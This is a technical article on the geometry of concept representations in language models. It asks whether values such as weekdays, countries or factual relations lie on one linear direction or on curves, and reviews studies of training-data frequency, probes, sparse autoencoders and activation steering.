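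The number of values in a category doesn't determine how they are spaced. Seven values can form a cycle or a regular simplex, in which every pair is the same distance apart. The number of dimensions also can't be used to distinguish a category the model has learned from a list of random words, since five kinds of animal and five groups of unrelated objects both span four dimensions.

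## Does frequent appearance in training data make a concept linear?

Facts that appear often in training text are easier to recover with a linear map, but there is little evidence that frequency puts a concept's values on a single line. Unlike the number of values or their order, frequency depends on the training text, so it can differ between models for the same concept. The main evidence comes from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). Merullo, Smith and colleagues counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", appear together in a model's training text, and measured how well a linear map recovers one from the other.

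### From a subject to its object

A fact of this kind has a subject (France), a relation (capital city) and an object (Paris). Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model turns the activation $s$ at "France" into a last-layer activation $o$ at the end of the prompt, which makes "Paris" the most likely next word. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) approximates this step with a single affine map for all countries, $o \approx W s + b$, called a linear relational embedding. Sakata and colleagues fitted maps of the same form from cities to countries.

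The map comes from the model's own computation rather than from a trained probe. Let $F(s)$ be what the later layers compute from $s$. The Jacobian $J$ of $F$ is a table of slopes, which records how fast each output coordinate changes when one nudges each input coordinate. Near a known subject $s_i$, the model therefore behaves roughly like $F(s_i) + J_i(s - s_i)$. Averaging this over eight known subjects gives

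$$W = \text{mean}(J_i), \qquad b = \text{mean}\big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big).$$

Hernandez and colleagues found that the slopes were too small, by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3 in four relations they checked, so they multiply $W$ by a constant when they use the map to predict objects.

Two scores measure the quality of the map. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map gives the same next token as the full model. Causality tests the map in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet, the researchers take the activation $o'$ for "guitar" from a prompt about Cat Stevens and change the activation at "Miles Davis":

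$$s \leftarrow s + W^{\dagger}(o' - o).$$

Here $W^{\dagger}$ is a partial inverse that uses only the strongest directions of $W$. A full inverse would also divide by the small slopes in the weakest directions, which would amplify the noise there. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of them. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method they tried exceeded 6%, although the model could name the chief executives of 69 companies. The researchers could not explain why faithfulness varied so much between relations.

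### Counting facts in two trillion tokens

Merullo and colleagues looked for the explanation in the training text. They studied 24 factual relations from the same dataset in GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo. OLMo's developers publish its training text and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The study used eight checkpoints of each OLMo model, trained on between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens.

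For OLMo, the researchers rebuilt the training batches in their original order and searched them for about 10,000 subjects and objects. They counted a co-occurrence each time a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, the stretch of text that a model processes at once. The sequence might not state the fact, but earlier work had found co-occurrence to be a good stand-in for factual relations. For GPT-J, they could only count co-occurrences within documents over the whole dataset.

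A relation's causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with its average number of subject-object co-occurrences, compared with 0.66 for the subject's count alone and 0.59 for the object's. In OLMo 7B, average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations with more than about 1,000 co-occurrences. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. It was highest for the smallest model, but three models are too few to establish a trend with size.

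These thresholds aren't strict requirements, since some relations below them also had good linear maps. They apply to the average count across a relation's pairs, which a few very frequent pairs can raise sharply. If nine pairs appear 10 times each and one appears 10,000 times, the average is 1,009.

A model can answer correctly about a relation that a linear map captures poorly, such as the one between a star and its constellation. OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given five examples, but the linear map's causality score was 44%. Each star appeared together with its constellation only about 21 times on average in the training text.

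The correlation was weaker, at 0.42, for eight commonsense relations, such as the outside colour of a fruit. Co-occurrence may be a poor measure for these relations, because a model can learn what a historian does from many sentences that never contain the dataset's phrase "researching history".

### A linear map can preserve any shape

A linear relational embedding connects two sets of activations, and it can work perfectly whether or not either set lies on a line. Suppose a model places the seven weekdays evenly round a circle. The relation "the day after" then has an exact linear map, a rotation by one seventh of a turn:

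$$W = \begin{pmatrix} \cos 51.4^\circ & -\sin 51.4^\circ \\ \sin 51.4^\circ & \cos 51.4^\circ \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = 0.$$

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, a rotation, which is a linear map, carries each day to the next, including Sunday to Monday. Faithfulness and causality can then both be 100%, but the best single line captures only 50% of the variance between the days. Similarly, if four countries form a regular simplex and their capitals form another, a linear map can carry each country to its capital, but the best line captures only 33% of the variance in either set.

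The relevant property of $W$ is its rank, the number of independent directions in its output. If $W$ had rank one, all its outputs would lie on one line. Hernandez and colleagues found that edits in GPT-J worked better as they raised the rank of the partial inverse to about 256, then worse as they raised it further. The best rank also depends on noise, so this result doesn't show that countries or instruments occupy 256 dimensions, but it doesn't support the idea that these maps work through a single direction either.

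Hernandez and colleagues also tested a simpler map that adds the same vector to every subject, $o \approx s + b$, like the step from "king" to "queen" in word embeddings. It was less faithful than the full map for factual, commonsense, linguistic and bias-related relations. Even if it had worked, it would have shown only that the same vector leads from every country to its capital, not that the countries lie on a line.

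Merullo and colleagues therefore linked frequency to linearity, but not to encoding in a single dimension. The names of the months are common words, yet their representations form a circle, which needs two dimensions. More training text of the same kind would not flatten the circle into a line, because in the theory that explains it, the shape depends on how often words appear together relative to chance. Ten times as much text would multiply the counts by ten but leave these ratios unchanged.

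More text makes the ratios more accurate. Noisy estimates move a model's centroids away from their ideal arrangement in many directions, so less noise could raise the share of variance along the best line. For centroids evenly spaced on a circle, that share would still not exceed 50%. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) reports that the leading direction's share of the variation in concept representations grows over training, which is consistent with this account. However, training also changes many things other than the number of times a model has seen a concept.

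*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) tests frequency against shape more directly by comparing number words with equally frequent nouns. The number words formed a graded, roughly logarithmic arrangement but the nouns did not, so frequency alone evidently does not produce that arrangement. Distances between the nouns' activations correlated more strongly with differences in meaning (0.41 to 0.66) than with differences in frequency rank (0.04 to 0.17).

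### Frequent relations differ in other ways

Even the link between frequency and linear maps might have another cause. Merullo and colleagues could not afford to train models on altered text, so they draw no causal conclusion.

Their checkpoints rule out one alternative explanation, that linear maps appear only after a certain amount of training. Relations with enough co-occurrences tended to have high causality scores even at the earliest checkpoints, while the star relation still had a low score at the last one. But the checkpoints do not separate frequency from a relation's other features, which stay the same throughout training. For example, star names are still odd strings of letters and numbers, and people's mothers still have hundreds of different names. Within one relation, the co-occurrence count also grows with the total amount of training, so the eight checkpoints are not independent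 tests.

Accuracy may also explain the link between frequency and linearity. Models answer questions about common facts more accurately, and a linear map is unlikely to work well for facts the model gets wrong. In OLMo 7B, causality had a correlation of 0.74 with five-shot accuracy, not far below its 0.82 correlation with co-occurrence. The star and product-company relations are exceptions, but in the fully trained model, causality and accuracy differed by only 11 percentage points on average.

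Merullo and colleagues found some evidence that linearity helps predict how often a model saw something in training, beyond what accuracy predicts. They trained a regression model to predict how often an object appears in one language model's training text, then applied it to a different language model. When they trained it on OLMo and tested it on GPT-J, its predictions were within a factor of ten for 65% of objects using the linear-map scores, compared with 42% using only the model's accuracy and confidence. Predicting how often individual pairs co-occur was harder. When they trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, predictions using the linear-map scores were right 68% of the time, but always guessing the average was right 67% of the time. This result is surprisingly weak, given that co-occurrence frequency had the strongest correlation with causality across relations.

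The model's familiarity with the subject may matter more than its familiarity with the particular pair. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B. It again used averaged Jacobians, this time to read out what the model is ready to output about a name in the neutral prompt "{name} is known for", and checked how highly this readout ranked the answer to each relation's question. Although the readout contained no information about the relation, how highly it ranked the answers had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own linear map.

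Counts from the training text predicted faithfulness less well. The rank correlation was 0.46 for co-occurrence, 0.57 for the object's frequency and 0.14 for the subject's. Co-occurrence was no longer the best predictor, although its gap from the object's frequency means little with 28 relations. The two studies also differ in the model, the relations, the way of counting and the score, which for Merullo and colleagues was mostly causality. Frequency could still be the underlying cause if repeated statements of a fact make its object part of the model's representation of the subject.

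Rohweder and colleagues also found problems that make linear maps harder to detect for some relations. For example, the star name "rho01 Cnc" evokes machining, because "CNC" usually stands for computer numerical control. The star relation's low causality may come partly from ambiguous names rather than from rarity itself. Rare names are more likely to be ambiguous in this way, so the method could miss a linear map that exists for the intended subject.

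The number of possible answers also affects whether a map is faithful. When a relation has only a few answers, as with the gender of a first name, a map can be faithful while using little information about the subject. Maps for people's parents and for chief executives failed more often than the readout predicted, and nearly every subject in these relations has a different answer. Hernandez and colleagues had already suggested that a model cannot reliably encode such large sets of names linearly at one layer. If relations with many different answers also tend to have rarer subject-answer pairs, a correlation with frequency could partly reflect the number of answers.

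A small comparison within one relation avoids several of these problems. Rohweder and colleagues tested the map from country to capital on 22 countries whose capitals OLMo 3 named correctly. The map gave the right capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 countries the researchers added, which appear less often in text. For Morocco and Ivory Coast, it gave Paris. The relation and the model's accuracy are the same for both groups, so the gap suggests that frequency matters. But a gap at least this large in the expected direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

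### Common and rare analogies

An older result for word embeddings separates the effect of frequency from the condition for linearity. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, asked when one vector leads from the first word to the second in every pair of a relation. Their answer uses a quantity called the co-occurrence shifted PMI:

$$\text{csPMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + \log p(x,y),$$

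where $p(x,y)$ is the probability that the two words appear together, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are their separate probabilities. Under idealised assumptions, including that the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence table exactly, the squared distance between two words falls linearly as their csPMI rises. Equal csPMI therefore means equal distance.

For "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" to form a parallelogram, opposite sides must have the same length. So csPMI must be the same for king–queen as for man–woman, and for king–man as for queen–woman. The four words must also lie in one plane. None of these conditions requires the words to appear often, so rare pairs could in principle satisfy them too. The log-odds condition of Jiang and colleagues also compares probabilities and requires no minimum number of examples.

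Frequency matters in practice because embedding methods reproduce the statistics of common pairs more accurately. Counts are also noisier for rare pairs. If co-occurrences vary like independent random events, a count of $n$ has a typical relative error of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The table shows the median number of co-occurrences in Wikipedia for five of the fourteen relations that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested, and the typical relative error calculated from each median.

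| Relation | Median co-occurrences | Typical error of the count | Analogies solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and US state | 4,483 | 1.5% | 74% |
| Common country and capital | 3,436.5 | 1.7% | 95% |
| Adjective and comparative | 194.5 | 7% | 87% |
| Adjective and opposite | 49 | 14% | 55% |
| Country and currency | 19 | 23% | 9% |

Frequency predicts how well analogies work, but not perfectly. City-state pairs appear together more often than any other pairs in the study, yet their analogies work less well than those for comparatives. The csPMI of city-state pairs also varies much more from pair to pair.

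Across all fourteen relations, the share of analogies solved has a rank correlation of 0.71 with median frequency and −0.71 with the variance of csPMI. The two predictors are not independent, because a small change in a rare pair's count can greatly shift its csPMI. Frequency may help mainly by letting the vectors reproduce a regularity already in the text.

The two members of a pair do not need to co-occur often, since the gender analogy that Korchinski and colleagues studied and the circle of months both survive when the relevant pairs are deleted from the co-occurrence counts. A high pair count may therefore be a sign that a model has seen the subject and object in many informative contexts, rather than the cause of the linear map.

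### Nine topics in a mixture-of-experts model

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) found no clear effect of frequency on a different kind of steering. They mainly studied Qwen3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model in which every layer has 128 small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, and the 8 with the highest scores process the token.

For each of nine topics, the researchers found the expert to which the model most often routed the topic's words at each layer. They then added a constant to those experts' scores while the model processed a neutral prompt. Promoting experts chosen using Chinese religious words made English religious words 7.1 times as likely as promoting random experts did. The method also steered money strongly and law weakly. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. Even for religion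 and money, the model's generated text hardly changed.

Neither a topic's word frequency nor its distinctiveness (how far its word vectors stand apart from those of other topics) predicted whether it responded. Both correlations were 0.11, but with only nine topics, the true values could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The topics are also all common, so they may all appear far more often than is needed for extra exposure to stop making a difference.

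Athmaram and colleagues also intervened on the choice of experts rather than on a concept's direction. They changed which experts processed the activation entering the layer and how much weight each one received, but left the activation itself unchanged, whereas ordinary steering adds a vector to it. A topic such as food could have a direction in the activations even if no single expert per layer specialises in it. The result is therefore evidence that frequency does not predict control through experts, but it provides little evidence about whether frequent concepts have linear representations.

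### Changing the training text

Testing whether frequency causes linearity requires changing how often a fact appears and training the model again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this for factual accuracy in *Rewriting History*. They identified facts that OLMo 2 learned between two early checkpoints, replaced the documents in which a fact's subject and object appeared together, and repeated that stretch of training from the earlier checkpoint. They kept the rest of the text and its order the same.

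Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, while accuracy on other facts barely changed. Moving documents with co-occurrences to an earlier stretch of training led the model to learn more of the facts early. The repeated runs show that co-occurrences help a model learn facts, which Merullo and colleagues could not establish by comparing relations.

But co-occurrences were only part of the cause. With these removed, the model's accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if it had always given the most common answer for each relation. It could have learned the facts from text it had seen earlier and from documents that mention only the subject or only the object. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced those documents as well, the model no longer learned the facts. That meant changing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5% to 5% when they removed only co-occurrences.

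Nadkarni and colleagues measured whether the model chose the right answer, not whether a linear map could recover it or how the activations were arranged. OLMo 7B can name constellations without a good linear map for them, so a change in accuracy doesn't establish a change in linearity. The retrained checkpoints could be used to test both linearity and the arrangement of activations directly, since they were trained on the same facts at different frequencies with nearly everything else unchanged.

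## How can a predicted shape be tested against a single direction?

To test a predicted shape, a researcher can first work out, before looking at any activations, how the centroids would spread if they formed that shape and how they would spread if they lay on a line. The researcher then compares the measured spread with controls and checks that it holds for values and contexts left out of the fitting. Finally, the researcher moves activations along a line and along the predicted shape, and compares the effects on the model's output. The days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B are a good example because researchers have already carried out several of these steps on them.

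### Start with a prediction

The seven days of the week form a cycle, because Monday follows Sunday. According to the co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues, a model should encode such a cycle as a closed curve. The alternatives are a straight line, an open curve (if the model represents the week as a range from Monday to Sunday) and a regular simplex (if the model doesn't encode the order of the days).

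Each shape has its own spectrum, which is the shares of its variance along the line where it varies most, then along the perpendicular line where it varies most, and so on. The figures for the two curves use a co-occurrence width of 0.5.

| Shape of seven centroids | First direction | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Open curve | 36% | 23% | 14% |
| Closed curve | 30% | 30% | 12% |
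| Regular simplex | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The first share easily rules out a straight line but barely separates the two curves. The second share separates them better. But noise makes two equal shares unequal, so a gap of a few percentage points between them does not rule out a closed curve. Recomputing the spectrum on random resamples of the sentences shows roughly how large a gap noise can produce.

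### Vary the contexts

If every sentence uses the same template, each centroid includes that template's effect on the word. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured this effect by putting about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into five others that drew attention to, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. They recorded how each word's activation moved. The movements typically pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from their average direction, and no single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variance among them.

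Subtracting the mean of the centroids removes any movement shared by all seven days, but a movement specific to Tuesday still changes their shape. The contexts could mix calendar questions with diary entries, timetables and news reports. It is also worth finding the best line from half of the contexts and measuring how much of the variance it explains in the other half.

### Shuffle the labels

Shuffling the day labels among the sentences shows what the spectrum looks like when the labels carry no information. Each shuffled centroid estimates the same overall mean. If the activations have total variance $V$ and each of $k$ values has $n$ sentences, the squared distances from the shuffled centroids to their mean add up to about $(k-1)V/n$. The total for the real labels should be much larger.

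If one coordinate of the activations varies far more than the others, even centroids computed from shuffled labels lie almost on a line. A first component that explains 95% of the variance among the centroids is therefore weak evidence for a single direction if shuffled labels also give 95%.

Hu and colleagues used 200 shuffles for a similar purpose, comparing geometry between models. They counted the real result as one more shuffle, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/201, or about 0.5%.

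This control does not test the order of the days, because the spectrum stays the same if we swap the labels of two centroids. To test the order, we need to score every possible arrangement and see where the calendar order ranks. Seven values have 360 different cyclic orders if we ignore the starting point and the direction of travel, so the calendar order would rank first by chance only 0.28% of the time. Four seasons have only three cyclic orders, too few for a convincing test.

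Another control replaces the weekdays with seven unrelated nouns that are about as common and have the same number of tokens. This control is useful because a method can find an impressive shape even in unrelated words, as the nonsense categories showed.

### Leave out a day

We can leave out one day and test whether the other six predict its position. A simple guess for Wednesday's centroid is the midpoint between Tuesday's and Thursday's. We can then compare its error with the error from guessing the mean of the other six centroids, which ignores the order of the days.

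If the days of the week lie on a perfect circle, estimating a day's position as the midpoint of its two neighbours gives 32% of the error of using the mean of the other six days. On a regular simplex the figure is 113%, so the midpoint is a worse estimate than the mean. On an evenly spaced line, the midpoint is exactly right for every day except the first and last, which have only one neighbour.

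The test is less decisive for the closed curve that the theory predicts, where the ratio is 86%. The faster waves put neighbouring days on opposite sides of the circle's plane, which the midpoint does not reflect. Projecting the centroids onto their two leading directions before guessing would make the circle easier to detect, if the researcher chooses those directions without using the missing day.

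### Fit several shapes to the same activations

Supervised multi-dimensional scaling, introduced by Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turns each candidate shape into a table of ideal distances. For weekdays, Monday and Sunday are six steps apart on a line and one step apart on a circle, while in a simplex every pair is equally far apart. The method looks for a linear map $W$ from the activations to three dimensions that reproduces these distances $d_{ij}$ as closely as possible. It then measures the error on activations left out of the fitting:

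$$\text{stress} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|Wx_i - Wx_j\| - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}.$$

The candidate shape with the lowest stress fits best. Tiblias and colleagues tried seven candidates on eight tasks about time, in models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Calendar dates mostly fitted a circle best, and lengths of time fitted a line with logarithmic spacing. They also checked the method by shuffling the labels. In this test, each label combined a length of time with its starting date, and the ideal distances were those between points on a flat plane. The negative logarithm of the stress, which is higher for a better fit, was 2.2 to 2.6 with the real labels and about 0.5 with shuffled ones.

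The best-fitting shape depended on the question as well as the concept. Dates formed a circle at the prompt's last token when the prompt asked who did something first, but they formed clusters when the same text ended by asking who was born in spring.

Low stress on a circle does not prove that the centroids form one, because $W$ can discard every dimension that doesn't fit. If the seven centroids are in general position, $W$ can place them on a circle or on a line, just as a linear probe can assign them any seven numbers. The researcher has to hold out whole days, because holding out sentences doesn't help if every day still appears in the fitting data.

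It may also explain why rival shapes often get similar scores. For the locations of cities in Llama 3.2 3B, a sphere scored 2.29 and the next-best shape scored 2.12. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may build several valid representations of one concept, but a linear map could also extract several shapes from a single set of centroids.

They also added noise to the first layer's activations along the directions the method had found. Accuracy fell even when the noise affected only two dimensions, whereas noise in fewer than 100 random dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore depends on information in that subspace, though the experiment does not show that it depends on the circle.

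### Count the functions that a probe can predict

Modell's Manifold Probe, which found the curve of release dates in Llama 2 7B, works without a list of candidate shapes. It first finds the function $f_1$ of the concept's value that a weighted sum of the activation predicts best. It then looks for a second function, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the predictions fail on held-out examples. A concept on a single line should yield only one such function.

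The probe's second stage finds the direction $u_k$ in which the activation moves when $f_k$ changes. Together these give the shape,

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots,$$

where $z$ is the concept's value. The number of functions is not enough by itself, because a function can be easy to predict and still account for very little variance. Since the functions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the share on the best line is the largest eigenvalue of $\sum_k u_k u_k^\top$ divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues.

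Modell's derivation assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text. Release dates may violate this assumption, since a probe could identify the 1970s from disco titles even if the model didn't represent the date. The extra functions would then describe musical genres rather than a curve of dates.

A simpler approach is to add directions one at a time and check whether they help. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) reports that, in the later layers of several models, one direction separated concrete from abstract items with an AUROC of about 0.9, meaning that it ranked a random concrete item above a random abstract one about 90% of the time. Using two, three or four directions made the separation worse. This result favours a single direction, but a classifier fitted to the larger subspace could give the extra directions zero weight, so the decline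 may come from the scoring method. The task also has only two categories, so it gives little evidence about how intermediate degrees of concreteness are arranged.

### Sparse autoencoders split a curve into pieces

A sparse autoencoder is a poor way to count a concept's dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which it can represent a curve:

- In capture, a small fixed group of dictionary vectors spans the whole curve, and the same group is active at every point on it.
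- In shattering, each vector covers its own stretch of the curve, and vectors for different stretches are rarely active together.
- In dilution, many vectors overlap, and no small group accounts for the curve.

One study tested five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each concept, it added dictionary vectors one by one and measured how much of the shape the group could reconstruct. The improvement levelled off only when the number of vectors was well above the shape's number of dimensions, which indicates dilution. For weekdays, different vectors responded to different days, so someone who inspected them one at a time could easily miss the closed curve. For years, most autoencoders learned some vectors that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

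The number of vectors depends partly on the autoencoder. In tests on artificial data with known shapes, changing how many vectors could be active at once moved the autoencoder from shattering to capture and then to dilution.

Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping dictionary vectors that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail, because vectors for distant parts of a curve need not be similar, and those that span a plane may be orthogonal. They instead grouped vectors using a fitted model that estimates how strongly each pair promotes or suppresses each other's activity, after allowing for how often each is active. Strong suppression is as informative as strong promotion, since the vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday should rarely be active at the same token. These groups matched the known concepts better than groups based on similar directions,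 but the comparison covered only three concepts with three vectors each, so it is not yet clear how well the method works in general.

### Reading and storage directions can be almost orthogonal

The cat and mood example showed that a probe's weights can point in a different direction from the one in which the network stores a feature. Garg and colleagues prove that the two directions can be almost orthogonal for every feature at once, even when the probes work well.

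Their construction starts with $m + 2$ vectors of length 1 that are nearly orthogonal to one another: $c_1, \dots, c_m$, $p$ and $q$. The network stores feature $i$ along $a_i$, and the probe reads it with $b_i$:

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda p, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda q.$$

The dot product $b_i \cdot a_i$ is about 1, and $b_i \cdot a_j$ is about 0 for any other feature $j$, so each probe responds only to its own feature. But the cosine between $a_i$ and $b_i$ is about $1/(1+\lambda^2)$, which for $\lambda = 3$ is 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees.

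Steering with the probe vector $b_i$ would fail in this network, because adding it to the activation raises the reading of feature $i$ by 10 and the reading of every other feature by 9. Adding $a_i$ raises only feature $i$, by 1. Reading with $a_i$ fails in the same way as steering with $b_i$. Any two probe vectors have a cosine of 0.9, even if their features are unrelated.

This arrangement requires long vectors. Garg and colleagues show that if no storage or probe vector is longer than $\gamma$ and the readings are nearly exact, the cosine between a feature's storage and probe vectors is at least about $1/\gamma^2$. If all the vectors have length close to 1, each feature's storage and probe directions must nearly coincide. The vectors in the example have length 3.16, which allows a cosine as low as 0.1.

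The proof shows what is possible, which may not be what happens in language models. It still means that claims about storage should not rest on probe weights alone, or claims about reading on a difference of means alone. If the estimated directions differ, one of them may still be right for storage or for reading.

### Move along the line and along the curve

The final step is to compare interventions along the predicted curve with interventions along a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged the layer-28 activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. To move from the Monday average to the Thursday average, they replaced the activation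 with 50 successive points, either on the curve or on the straight line between the two.

If the days lay in order on one line, the straight and curved paths between them would be the same. On a circle of radius 1, the straight path from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where no day is clearly favoured. In the experiment, following the curve changed the model's answer from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. Along the straight path, probability jumped between non-adjacent days.

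Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by how far the output probabilities were from those the model produces without intervention. A lower score is better, and the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Concept | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve also did better for letters and ages, which are ordered but not cyclic. This agrees with the theory that ordered quantities lie on open curves.

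The comparison is evidence against a straight line, but it cannot distinguish a circle from a simplex. If the days formed a simplex, with all seven equally far apart, a path to Thursday through the centroids of Tuesday and Wednesday would still produce those two days as answers, and the direct path would still skip them. Curves through the same centroids in shuffled order would be a useful control.

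Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from the output, searching for activations that would make it pass through the days in their natural order, and checked whether these activations followed the fitted curve. The match had an $R^2$ of 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages it was only 0.47, compared with 0.24. The search was confined to 32 leading directions of the activations, but it did not have to follow the curve, so this is stronger evidence that the model's output depends on the curved arrangement.

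### MAxBench and the importance of location

In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods for steering concepts with many values. They used six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) and four models. For most concepts, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending with each value, and the researchers recorded the activation just before the value.

Each method turns these activations into a region of the space, such as a line, an affine subspace or a curve. The researchers drew random points $s$ from the region and mixed them into the model's activation $h$ while it answered unrelated requests:

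$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)h + \alpha s.$$

Another language model rated the answers on whether they mentioned the concept, read fluently, followed the request and covered a variety of values. The final score combines these four ratings and runs from 0 to 2. The table shows averages over the concepts.

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one direction | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
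| Differences of means, affine subspace | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Random points around the concept's mean | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

Appapogu and colleagues conclude that a single direction does not capture such concepts well. But the first two rows differ in what they contrast as well as in the number of dimensions. The single direction runs from text without animals to text with animals, while the affine subspace comes from differences between animals.

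The two methods also sample around different points, because the affine subspace is centred on the concept's mean activation and the single direction passes through the origin. The multiplier for each sample comes from a bell curve centred on zero, so about half of the samples along the single direction should point away from the concept.

A fairer test compares a one-dimensional affine subspace, which is a line that need not pass through the origin, with affine subspaces of several dimensions. Scores stayed nearly flat from 1 to 16 dimensions, rising slightly for some concepts, but removing the offset lowered them in all four models.

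In Gemma 3 1B, random points around the concept's mean scored 1.39 without any preferred directions, so location alone could account for about two thirds of the gap between 1.04 and 1.59. In the other three models, these random points did worse than the single direction, so the right directions matter there too. This doesn't show that many directions are necessary. The flat scores also don't prove that animals lie on a line, since the benchmark may be insensitive to the number of dimensions.

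For the days of the week, the researchers also tested the fitted closed curve of Wurgaft and colleagues. They tested the other methods with some days left out of the data, and the curve both with all the days and with some left out.

| Method, days only | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one direction | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Best affine subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
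| Closed curve, some days missing | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Closed curve, all days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |

The curve scores 1.93 in Gemma 3 27B, far above the single direction's 1.33, but the affine subspaces also beat the single direction by most of that margin. When days were missing for both methods, the curve only tied with the best affine subspace in Gemma and lost to it in the other two models. MAxBench is therefore good evidence that steering should start from the right region of the space, but weak evidence about the concept's shape within that region.

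### No study has compared several properties at once

No study seems to have measured the dimension of many concepts and related it to several of their properties at once. Tiblias and colleagues come closest, since the best-scoring shape in each of their tasks made sense for the concept and the question. But almost all of their tasks are about time, and their main analysis fixes the number of dimensions at three. Three dimensions are enough to place four seasons at equal distances from each other, but seven unrelated values would need six.

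Hu and colleagues studied far more words and found that more concrete words moved in more consistent directions when the context changed. The rank correlations between concreteness and deviation from the average direction ranged from −0.21 to −0.41. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. Both results are about how context moves individual words, so they don't show how many dimensions a concept's values occupy.

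To find out which properties predict a concept's dimension, a study would need concepts in which those properties vary separately. Weekdays are cyclic, few in number and common in text, so we cannot learn from them alone which of these properties matters. The signs of the zodiac match the months in number and cyclic order but are rarer, and twelve common nouns could match the months in frequency without forming a cycle. The study would also need many such concepts. Even a linear regression on six properties has seven unknowns, counting the intercept, so the six concepts in MAxBench would be too few however precisely we measured their dimensions.
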